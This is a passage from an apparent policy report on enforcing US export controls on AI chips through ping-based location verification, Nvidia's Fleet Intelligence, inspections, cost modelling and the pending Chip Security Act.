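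The governments' public commitments differ somewhat. In May 2025, the UAE pledged to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States, including protections against diverting American technology. The White House referred more generally to protecting American technology from foreign influence in its summary of the Saudi AI agreement that November.

On July 10, 2026, BIS further eased its controls on the UAE by removing the country from two groups whose members can use fewer license exceptions. It still limited access to AI chips to approved entities, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). Approval matters there because Abu Dhabi is planning a cluster of AI data centers that would draw 5 gigawatts of power.

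The public Emirati commitments are more specific than the Saudi ones because they address diversion directly. But neither set of public statements gives the details that the October 2024 rule did, such as how often a data center must report its inventory, whether it must name its customers and when US officials may inspect it. The licenses may contain all of these terms and stricter ones. Without seeing the licenses, an outsider cannot tell whether BIS has secured better access in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh than it would have under the VEU program.

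## How an AI chip can give evidence of its location

Ping-based (or delay-based) location verification, the example BIS gave in the AI Diffusion Rule, times signals between a chip and nearby servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds to a server very quickly must be close to it.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes how the method could work for these chips. Grunewald's think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), published the paper.

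### A signed reply

Suppose BIS wants to use a landmark server (a trusted server at a known place) in Singapore to check a chip that belongs in the Johor data center. One exchange goes as follows.

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark and presents a certificate that its manufacturer issued.
2. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts timing.
3. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends back the signature.
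4. The landmark stops timing when the reply arrives, then checks the signature with the chip's public key.
5. If the signature is valid, the landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

A digital signature is a calculation that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The chip signs its reply to prove its identity, which is called attestation. Without the signature, the reply would show only that some machine was near the landmark. The random number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance or reuse an old one.

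Most AI chips cannot manage an internet connection, so an ordinary processor in the same server passes on their messages. An anonymous design paper with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, specifies that this processor should only relay what the AI chip has signed and must have no access to the signing key.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a variant in which the landmark and the chip swap roles. The chip times the landmark's reply and works out its own position. It can then report only that it is in a permitted area, without revealing even a rough location. The landmark has to prove its identity too, because otherwise the chip could not trust the timing.

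### From milliseconds to kilometers

Let d be the distance between the landmark and the chip, v the speed of the signal, s the time the chip takes to sign, and T the time the landmark measures. The signal has to cover at least the distance d in each direction, so

T ≥ 2d/v + s.

Since s cannot be negative, it follows that

d ≤ vT/2.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds at most 100 km to the possible distance. In a vacuum it travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the limit for any route or medium is 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time.

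| Round trip | Limit in fiber | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |

If the chip in Johor replies to the Singapore landmark in 2 ms, it is within 300 km of Singapore. The island of Hainan, the nearest likely site for a data center in China, is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere farther north. Any reply within about 13 ms would rule out Hainan.

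If the reply takes 30 ms, the chip could be up to 4,500 km away. Hong Kong and Shanghai are within that range, but so is Johor, so the slow reply neither confirms the declared location nor proves that the chip was diverted.

A chip can reply slowly even when it is in its declared location, partly because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that traveled 11,050 km, although the cities are only about 7,500 km apart. It also found that an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away.

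These delays can only add time, so the landmark repeats the exchange and keeps the fastest reply. The unsigned design paper suggests about 20 attempts. If the replies take 2, 3 and 9 ms, only the 2 ms reply is used to set the limit.

Signing time, like a slow route, makes a chip appear farther away than it is. A chip that needed 20 ms to sign could sit beside the landmark and still appear to be up to 3,000 km away. Subtracting the signing time would require knowing that no chip could sign faster. The method therefore needs both a fast signature and a fast connection for short distances.

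### Which limit to use

An example from IAPS shows how much depends on the choice between the two limits. A chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka with a one-way time of 4.665 ms. At the speed of light in fiber, the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, so it cannot be in China. A circle of that radius reaches North Korea, but IAPS considers it very unlikely that a chip there could reply so fast, given the country's poor connections. If the buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time would have been about 24 ms and the limit 4,848 km, which would not have ruled out China.

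The strict limit would place the Tokyo chip within about 1,400 km of Osaka. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the result would narrowly fail to rule out Shanghai, even though the chip really is in Tokyo. IAPS expects, based on its own trials with real ping times, that the strict limit would often leave legitimate chips unconfirmed, perhaps more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem in this case because the chip could respond to it much faster.

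A third option is to calibrate the limit by timing signals between landmarks a known distance apart, then using the results to estimate how far away a machine could be for each delay. This gives smaller circles because it allows for ordinary detours. But the curve proposed in the unsigned design paper covers only about 95% of the measurements, so roughly one in 20 would come from a machine farther away than the curve allows. BIS can use a calibrated limit to help choose whom to question, but the strict limit is better evidence against a company that disputes the result.

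### Narrowing the area

With several landmarks, each reply gives a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. According to IAPS, the precision ranges from about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and on how close the landmarks are. Researchers cited in the unsigned design paper located machines to within about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States with 450.

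*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on a rented cloud machine with an AI chip. Using response times measured from stations around the world, the test rejected nine of 11 false locations and accepted the true one. The calculation excluded one of the 169 stations that responded because its round-trip time was physically impossible for its registered location, which was evidently wrong. The result is encouraging, but the stations timed replies from the machine as a whole, not a signed reply from the chip.

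Even accuracy to within 100 km is too coarse for some borders. The strait between Johor and Singapore is about a kilometer wide at its narrowest, so a chip that replies to the Singapore landmark in 2 ms could be in Johor, in Singapore or on a nearby Indonesian island. BIS would need a landmark in or right beside the data center to tell these apart. A reply in 0.05 ms would put the chip within 7.5 km of that landmark.

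Showing that a chip is not in China is therefore much easier than showing that it is in the data hall named on the license. A company could probably sell its servers to a firm across town without being detected.

### Keys, software, landmarks and a registry

A location check that relies on a secret key works only if the key stays inside the chip. James Petrie, a specialist in computing security, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's public documents place the key on the chip itself, where it is very small and hard to remove (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). But the owner has physical access to the chip and can spend months trying to extract the key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy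 in small tests, which do not establish how well it would work on hundreds of thousands of chips.

The chip also needs software to respond to the landmark. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, thought Nvidia could add this in a firmware update with little work, because the communication hardware is already there. The data center also has to let the messages through its firewall, so the owner has to cooperate.

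The landmarks can be ordinary servers in commercial data centers, preferably with direct connections to the networks that the chips use. IAPS estimates that several dozen at most would be enough worldwide to check that chips are not in restricted countries. A few would cover Western Europe or South America, while places near China or Russia would need one for each major city or district. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, but locating chips accurately everywhere is harder than ruling out a few countries.

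Finally, BIS needs a registry of each chip's serial number, buyer and declared site, because a signed reply can show that a particular chip is within 300 km of Singapore but not whether it is supposed to be there. Owners would have to update the registry when they sold, moved or scrapped a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a registry to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material.

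BIS also needs the registry to know which chips have failed to respond. If the registry lists 4,000 chips in Johor and only 3,600 respond, BIS has 400 serial numbers to ask about. But a registry that covers only direct exports from the United States will miss later resales, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that recording shipments between third countries would require cooperation that some companies and governments may not give.

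A change over time can reveal more than a single measurement. If response times for all 4,000 chips rise from 2 ms to 30 ms overnight, a network provider has probably changed the route. If only 400 chips slow down this way while their neighbors still respond in 2 ms, rerouting is a less likely explanation. The unsigned design paper recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip, so that a temporary fault does not lead to an accusation.

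### When no reply comes

Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it provides no evidence during shipping or storage. In the Super Micro case, it could not have distinguished genuine servers in storage from dummies, because neither would have responded. A rule requiring every chip to respond within, say, 60 days of delivery would at least have made a long period without a response a reason to investigate.

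Chips that are switched off or isolated from the internet also send no response. Some data centers isolate their servers for good security reasons, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, suggests periodic on-site audits in such cases.

Even when a chip replies, the reliability of the result depends on the key, the landmarks and the network path between the chip and the landmarks. Measurements from a landmark that someone else controls can't be trusted, so IAPS recommends locked racks and servers that can run only the landmark software. The tighter limits also assume that signals travel over ordinary internet connections. IAPS concludes that the method would deter most companies but could not reliably stop a state that was willing to spend heavily and did not mind being caught. It still considers the method useful, comparing it to a spam filter that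 misses some messages.

### Satellites, network addresses and hidden trackers

Other methods can be more precise or can follow goods in transit, but they locate different things.

| Method | What it locates | Precision | Works during shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based verification | A running chip that holds the key | About 10 to 1,000 km | No |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver attached to the chip or server | About 3 to 100 m | Only with power and a clear signal |
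| Network address | An internet connection | Depends on public records | No |
| Hidden tracker | The package or server that contains it | Not public | Yes |

A satellite receiver, such as a GPS receiver, calculates its own position and reports it. Satellite signals are weak and often don't get through a data center's walls, and civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and easy to fake. Adding a receiver or antenna would also take up scarce space on the chip. Europe's Galileo satellites now send signals that a receiver can authenticate. The unsigned design paper suggests using these signals to supplement ping times at sites near a border, if the owner installs an antenna.

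A network address is a number that identifies a connection on the internet, and public records link many addresses to places. Websites use these records to guess a visitor's country. But the records describe the connection, not the machine using it, and they can be wrong or out of date. An address in Johor is a useful clue to a chip's location, but unlike a fast signed reply, it does not limit where the chip can be.

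Neighboring systems could also exchange signals to detect whether one has moved away. Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida, described this technique in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. It would reveal the sale of 50 servers out of 500, but not the removal of all 500 together.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared location methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It rated ping-based verification as more robust than the other remote methods of locating a chip.

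Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put physical location trackers in shipments of advanced chips they considered at high risk of diversion to China (republished in Harapan Daily as *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*). Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation. The trackers can help build criminal cases against those who profit from diverting chips.

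A tracker can follow a chip during shipment, when the chip cannot answer pings. It can show that a crate declared for Malaysia went on to Hong Kong, without the buyer's cooperation or the host government's consent. But someone has to suspect the shipment before it leaves, and the tracking ends once the recipient finds the device or separates it from the goods. Trackers therefore suit investigations of particular smugglers, while ping-based checks could cover every connected chip for years.

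### From prototype to Nvidia's fleet software

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of ping-based verification has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips, but they do not say how accurate it was. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also mentions a successful demonstration on the H100. The prototype suggests that chips already in data centers have the necessary hardware. It is not evidence that the method works on a large fleet or against an owner trying to defeat it.

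In 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built its own version, optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which summarizes the report, the software uses the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers instead of GPS. When Tom's Hardware asked about the software for its article *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Nvidia described a tool for monitoring the health, integrity and inventory of a fleet of chips, and did not formally confirm that it could determine location.

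The tool, Fleet Intelligence, is now free and generally available. Nvidia says the customer installs a small program on each server to report temperature, power use and faults. Once a day, or on request, the program also collects measurements that the chip has signed with its own credentials. Nvidia's attestation service compares these measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware.

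The signed reply identifies the chip, which is one half of ping-based verification. Nvidia's technical description does not specify whether the software ties that reply to a timing measurement. If the software times the server's connection separately, the delay limits where the server can be, and locating the chip depends on the link between the server and the chip.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power, so the requirement would apply to the Johor data center if that is its main business. Nvidia now describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the "identity and location" of their products for BIS audits, but the announcement does not explain how it measures location. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites to check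 that its products were still there. Martin (2026) points out in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the new measures particularly affect Nvidia's partners in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips, which is a large number for a tool introduced in 2025 but fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported by November of that year. The software can monitor Nvidia's older Hopper chips, but it offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin lines. The H200s that BIS has licensed for China are Hopper chips, so they cannot give this evidence through Fleet Intelligence. The prototype worked on the H100, which is also a Hopper chip, so the obstacle is probably Nvidia's software support and not the hardware.

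### Place, holder and use

A signed reply from a chip helps mainly with the first of the three questions in an end-use check, which is where the item is. A fast reply is strong evidence of the chip's location, because no company can make a signal travel faster than light. Replies can also be collected every day from every connected chip, while an officer visiting Johor for an afternoon can examine only a sample.

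The reply provides little evidence of who holds the chip. The key identifies only the chip, so the owner's name comes from the registry, which depends on what companies report. If the data center changed hands or leased its servers to another firm, the chips would still respond in 2 ms. Location data may help indirectly, because if chips that should be at three customers' sites all respond from one, that is a sign that someone has misreported the buyers.

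The reply reveals nothing about how the chip is being used. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports location verification, told AI Frontiers that this protects customers. For an export control officer, it is a limitation. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location means something only in context. That is right about who holds the chip and how it is used, but it understates the value of showing that a chip is not in a particular country.

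Megaspeed's chips would have been a good test of this method. Signed replies could have shown how many were running near its declared data centers, and the registry would have listed the serial numbers of the rest. This would not have answered the questions about Megaspeed's owners and customers.

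## Combining chip signals with inspections

### How many chips smugglers take to China

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. They would fill about 112 halls the size of the one in Johor, which holds 4,000 chips.

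Nobody has counted these chips, but Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained to Tavenner how their number is estimated. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research group, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, built statistical models on those reports to estimate the total. The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling remains hidden. For example, if the known schemes had moved 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 with half of all smuggling hidden and a million with 90% hidden.

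A single disputed case could also change an estimate. Megaspeed reportedly imported 136,000 chips. If all of them had gone to China, they would equal 30% of the 450,000, but public evidence does not establish that any did.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

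Feldgoise blames two features of the trade. US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so US law enforcement has few chances to intervene. A chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and any of them can divert it. Kondi used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace some of the routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

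Location checks would address only part of China's chip supply. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In such a case, the buyer hides its identity when it orders the chips, before they are made.

Feldgoise describes the aim of enforcement as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings, and he does not expect it to end smuggling. A method can therefore be useful even if it misses many individual chips.

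### What CSET and IAPS concluded

Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation (satellite positioning, network addresses and ping-based location verification). They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four, which for now would mean choosing between these two.

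The table compares CSET's conclusions with the ratings Avellar and Grunewald gave in their paper for IAPS. A dash means they did not rate the method separately.

| Method | Meets CSET's four criteria | Effectiveness, Avellar and Grunewald | Access required, Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes | High | Invasive |
| Ping-based verification | Yes | High | Not invasive |
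| Returning chips by mail | No | High | Relatively invasive |
| Video inspection | No | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Inventory management tools | No | – | – |
| Satellite positioning | No | – | – |
| Network addresses | No | – | – |

The clearest disagreement is over returning chips by mail. CSET rejects mail-in inspections as insecure, while Avellar and Grunewald expect trained embassy staff to recognize a forgery. CSET's position is more convincing when the owner can prepare a good replica, but mail-in inspections could still catch a reseller who no longer has the chip.

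CSET's criteria set a minimum standard for a method that a company might rely on alone, while Avellar and Grunewald grade each method and would use some of the weaker ones in a larger system. A video walkthrough can therefore fall short of CSET's standard and still help an officer decide whether to travel.

Avellar and Grunewald's ratings are their own judgments, not the results of trials. They reserve "high" for methods that are hard to evade for three kinds of adversary: brokers, companies that hide behind intermediaries, and well-resourced groups linked to a state. That rating seems generous for ping-based verification, because it fits the first two kinds of adversary better than the third. Avellar and Grunewald themselves warn that an adversary could use private fiber-optic lines to make a chip seem closer to a landmark, or take over the landmark itself, and IAPS had already concluded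 in 2024 that the method could not reliably stop a determined state.

CSET says ping-based verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which takes the figure from Tech Times. At that accuracy, it could not distinguish a chip in Johor from one in Singapore.

### Comparing the costs

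CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare physical inspections with ping-based verification, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. In every scenario, ping-based verification detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

This is good evidence that the conclusion does not depend on a single assumption about costs or smuggling. But all the scenarios come from the same model, so running more of them cannot correct for something the model leaves out. The result also covers only detection, and BIS needs more than detection to act. A missing reply gives it a reason to suspect a company, while a visit can produce documents and witnesses. CSET itself recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for follow-up.

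Avellar and Grunewald weighed spending, the burden on companies and the difficulty for BIS together, without formally modeling costs. They took their dollar figures from the 2024 IAPS paper, which put developing the firmware at less than $1 million and running the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In its own summary, IAPS put a software-only scheme at under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That lower figure probably leaves out a dedicated network of landmarks.

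For 100,000 chips, the landmarks would cost between $25 and $125 per chip each year. If the same network served a million chips, the cost would fall to between $2.50 and $12.50. The per-chip cost of inspections does not fall this way, because twice as many data centers need about twice as many visits.

### A layered system for 100,000 chips

Avellar and Grunewald propose using ping-based verification all the time, adding periodic video inspections as a second check, and saving visits for high-risk exports and unexplained results. A worked example shows how much depends on the video inspections.

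Suppose BIS has to monitor 100,000 AI chips abroad. The chips are supposed to be in 12,500 servers, ten at each of 1,250 sites. Smugglers have diverted 125 of the servers, or 1%, by taking five from each of 25 sites. Servers are the unit here because the eight chips in each one share a power supply and a network connection, so they tend to stop replying at the same time.

1. Signals. Landmarks query every chip throughout the month. Assume that 2% of the servers still at their sites fail to give a fast reply, because they are switched off, under repair, behind a firewall or on a slow network route. That puts about 248 honest servers on a list with the 125 diverted ones. About a third of the 373 servers on the list are diverted.
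2. Follow-up. Software repeats the measurements for a week from several landmarks. If a server still does not reply in time, BIS or an auditor asks the owner for a repair record or a live video. Assume that this clears 90% of the honest servers, leaving 25, and that the owners at five of the 25 smuggling sites talk their way out. The list now has 125 servers, of which 100 are diverted.
3. Visits. Officers visit the 20 smuggling sites still on the list and about 25 honest ones.

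After the follow-up, 80% of the servers on the list are diverted, compared with 1% of all servers, so a server picked from the list is 80 times as likely to be diverted as one picked at random. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that BIS has "no idea" which chips to investigate once they are overseas, and that even a country-level location would let it separate the chips that smugglers have probably not touched from the rest.

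The first month is the most productive. Once officers have dealt with the 20 smuggling sites, each later month brings about 25 more false alarms. If nobody diverts any more servers, officers make 317 visits in the year, 297 of them to honest companies. Even when the system works as designed, they find nothing wrong on about 15 out of 16 visits.

The next table shows how the number of wasted visits changes with the false-alarm rate, counting one visit for each honest server on the list.

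| Honest servers without a fast reply each month | Wasted visits a year without follow-up | Wasted visits a year with follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 743 | 74 |
| 2% | 2,970 | 297 |
| 5% | 7,425 | 743 |

At a 2% false-alarm rate and without the follow-up, false alarms from these 100,000 chips would require more visits than the 1,840 checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025. With the follow-up, the remaining false alarms would occupy two export control officers for a full year. For a million chips, these figures would be ten times higher, with 2,970 wasted visits even after a good follow-up.

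A small inspectorate would have to rank the alarms. In the example, each smuggling site is missing half its servers, while honest failures are scattered. If BIS visited only sites where at least two servers raised unexplained alarms in the same month, it would waste about three visits a year instead of 297. That assumes servers at honest companies fail independently, but often they don't, because a broken cooling system can force a company to shut down a whole row. Smugglers who knew the rule could also evade it by taking only one server from each site. BIS could respond by visiting every site with two or more alarms and a random share of the sites with only one.

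BIS should also visit a few sites where every chip replies on time. Otherwise, a company that had copied its chips' secret keys could fake the replies and avoid inspection.

### When visits alone would cost less

The same example shows why the number of chips matters to CSET's comparison. If each visit costs $10,000, the layered system costs between $5.7 million and $15.7 million in its first year, including the landmarks but not the firmware, and finds 100 diverted servers. Visiting all 1,250 sites once would cost $12.5 million and find all 125 diverted servers, if officers examined every server and nobody deceived them.

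| Chips monitored | Servers found per $1 million, layered system | Servers found per $1 million, visits alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 to 18 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 23 to 29 | 10 |

For the smaller number of chips, visits alone do better if the landmarks cost Avellar and Grunewald's upper figure, but for the larger number, the layered system does better at either price. CSET's result may therefore reflect how many chips a realistic system would have to cover. Visits alone would also require more staff than BIS has, since checking the sites for a million chips once would take 12,500 visits, almost seven times its current yearly total.

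Signals would also reveal diversion sooner than inspections. If each site receives one visit a year at a random date, a diverted server goes undetected for an average of six months. A monthly list would reveal the loss within weeks, when investigators have a better chance of tracing the server.

Used together, signals and visits can also expose deception that either would miss alone. Suppose a company borrows back 50 of its 500 servers for an inspection. The officer sees 500 genuine machines, but the reply records show that 50 of them had not replied for months and started again the day before the visit.

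### Adding checks on buyers and customers

Neither layer reliably shows who owns the chips or what they are computing. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose further checks on companies and their records, but they rate none of these as highly as a visit.

| Check | What it involves | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Following a random sample of chips from manufacturer to final site through contracts, shipping papers and receiving records | Low |
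| Enhanced customer checks | Looking through company filings for hidden owners before a sale | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Confirming that exporters really did the checks | Medium |
| Line-of-business checks | Comparing the customer's declared use of the chips with its ordinary business | Low |
| Computing audits | Adding up the computing power that a cloud company supplied to each customer | Medium |

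Customer checks happen before an export, so they complement chip signals, which begin only after the chips are running. Exporters would use commercial software to search company records for links to listed parties. The search depends on the quality of those records, and a newly created company may have almost none.

A computing audit comes closest to measuring use. For each customer, the cloud company multiplies four numbers: the chip's peak speed in operations per second, the share of that speed actually used, the seconds of use, and the number of chips. Suppose a customer of the Johor data center rents 400 chips for 30 days. If each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of it, the total is

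10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 400 ≈ 4.1 × 10^23 operations.

The auditor can compare chip-hours with the company's bills. Four hundred chips running for 30 days should produce 288,000 chip-hours, so if the company has billed only 200,000, it has to account for the other 88,000. The total may show that a supposed maker of phone apps used enough computing power to train a large AI model, although it does not reveal what the customer computed.

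BIS's November 2026 rule makes such records more useful, because data centers now need to know how much computing power they provide to Chinese companies. However, the rule's threshold concerns the capacity available to those companies at one time, so auditors would also have to count how many chips each customer could use at once. A customer could still rent only a little computing power from each of several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information to detect this, as banks do to detect fraud.

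### The Chip Security Act

Location checks on exported AI chips could soon become a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and its House backers include Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster. According to CSIS's summary, the original bill would require security mechanisms on high-performance AI chips before export and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

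The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within one year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. This duty would apply "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Commerce would have to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments.

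The bill allows the verification mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits or inventories also count, so ping-based verification is not required. Rehman reads the text as giving Commerce about four options, any one of which would be enough, so Commerce could comply by requiring audits alone. However, the example above suggests that audits and signals are much more useful together.

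The requirement covers chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. Under that wording, the requirement would apply to a chip already running in Johor only when its owner next sold or moved it. A firmware update could bring older chips into the system sooner, if their owners installed it.

Congress is now considering the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Members were already moving in July to include three measures on exports to China, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was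 the last lawmaker who needed to approve the three bills, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them.

The Chip Security Act appears to be one of the three measures. Another is the AI Overwatch Act, which would block for at least 18 months sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. But as of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text and could still change the deadlines or the permitted mechanisms.

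### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia has said its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone disable the chip remotely. The company's concern is reasonable in general, because a hostile government or a criminal might learn to use either one.

In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill prohibits such features, but the text it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The clause stops Commerce from using the bill to demand a kill switch, but it does not prohibit a manufacturer from adding one.

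The reply still holds for location. A chip can sign a number and return it without giving the landmark any control over the chip's work. Transformer adds that the method does not reveal an exact location or expose the data the chip is processing. But new firmware can contain mistakes that attackers exploit, so outside experts should test it before manufacturers install it on hundreds of thousands of chips.

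### Whether the requirement is practical

Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in complicated networks and interpreting their locations would require vast infrastructure and international cooperation. This objection is stronger against a system meant to follow every chip to a particular building than against one that only checks whether a chip can be shown to be outside China. IAPS thinks the second kind of system would need several dozen landmarks at most.

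Despite the industry's public opposition, Nvidia privately told Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 report in MIT Technology Review. The report alone would not settle the matter, because Foster wants the bill to pass and the conversation was private. But Nvidia is now imposing Fleet Intelligence on its own cloud customers, so it can hardly maintain that location checks are impossible.

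A voluntary scheme may not be enough, even if it is technically feasible. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a start date, listed the chips covered or said what will happen to customers that refuse. Nvidia also has not said whether BIS will receive the data outside an audit. Commerce could settle all of these points in a rule, which would also bind Nvidia's competitors.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in how it interprets a missing reply. In his written statement to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia was still investigating. He acknowledged that no company could stop smuggling alone. If a large customer's chips stopped replying, BIS would have good reason to want the measurements as well as Nvidia's explanation.

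### Periodic inspections and long deadlines

Rehman objects that the bill permits "periodic" inspections, which a company can prepare for by moving incriminating items before the auditors arrive. She argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The bill does not rule out either, so Commerce could require both in its rule, but it could not guarantee them abroad, because a host government may still insist on notice. Daily chip signals would make it easier to detect a company moving items before an inspection.

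Her other complaint is that the deadlines are too long. If smuggling continued at the estimated rate for 2024 and 2025, about 225,000 more chips would reach China during the year that Commerce has to act. Rehman acknowledges that the year is a maximum, so Commerce could act sooner. It might start with chips that already support attestation and with the countries that smugglers use most. But a rushed system could raise more false alarms, and a 5% false alarm rate would create two and a half times as many wasted visits as a 2% rate.

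### Concerns among foreign buyers

A foreign data center may not want chips that report to an American company or agency. CSIS asks whether such security requirements would preserve the world's trust in US technology. If they did not, some buyers might choose chips from another country, and the United States would lose the sale and any information about where the computing power was.

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

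Location checks can be designed to give buyers some protection. The chip can report only that it is in a permitted area, and manufacturers could publish the software so that buyers could confirm what it sends. CNAS (2025) recommends a version in which the owner uses the software to prove that a chip is not in China. An honest company in Malaysia could use this to answer an official's suspicions without opening its server hall.

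These safeguards would do less to satisfy Beijing. Chow reports that it denounced the measures in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains, and that objection would remain even if all the software's code were public. The bill is meant to keep certain chips out of China, so Chinese buyers have no reason to welcome better enforcement. The safeguards need to persuade buyers in Malaysia, the UAE and other places where the United States still wants to sell.
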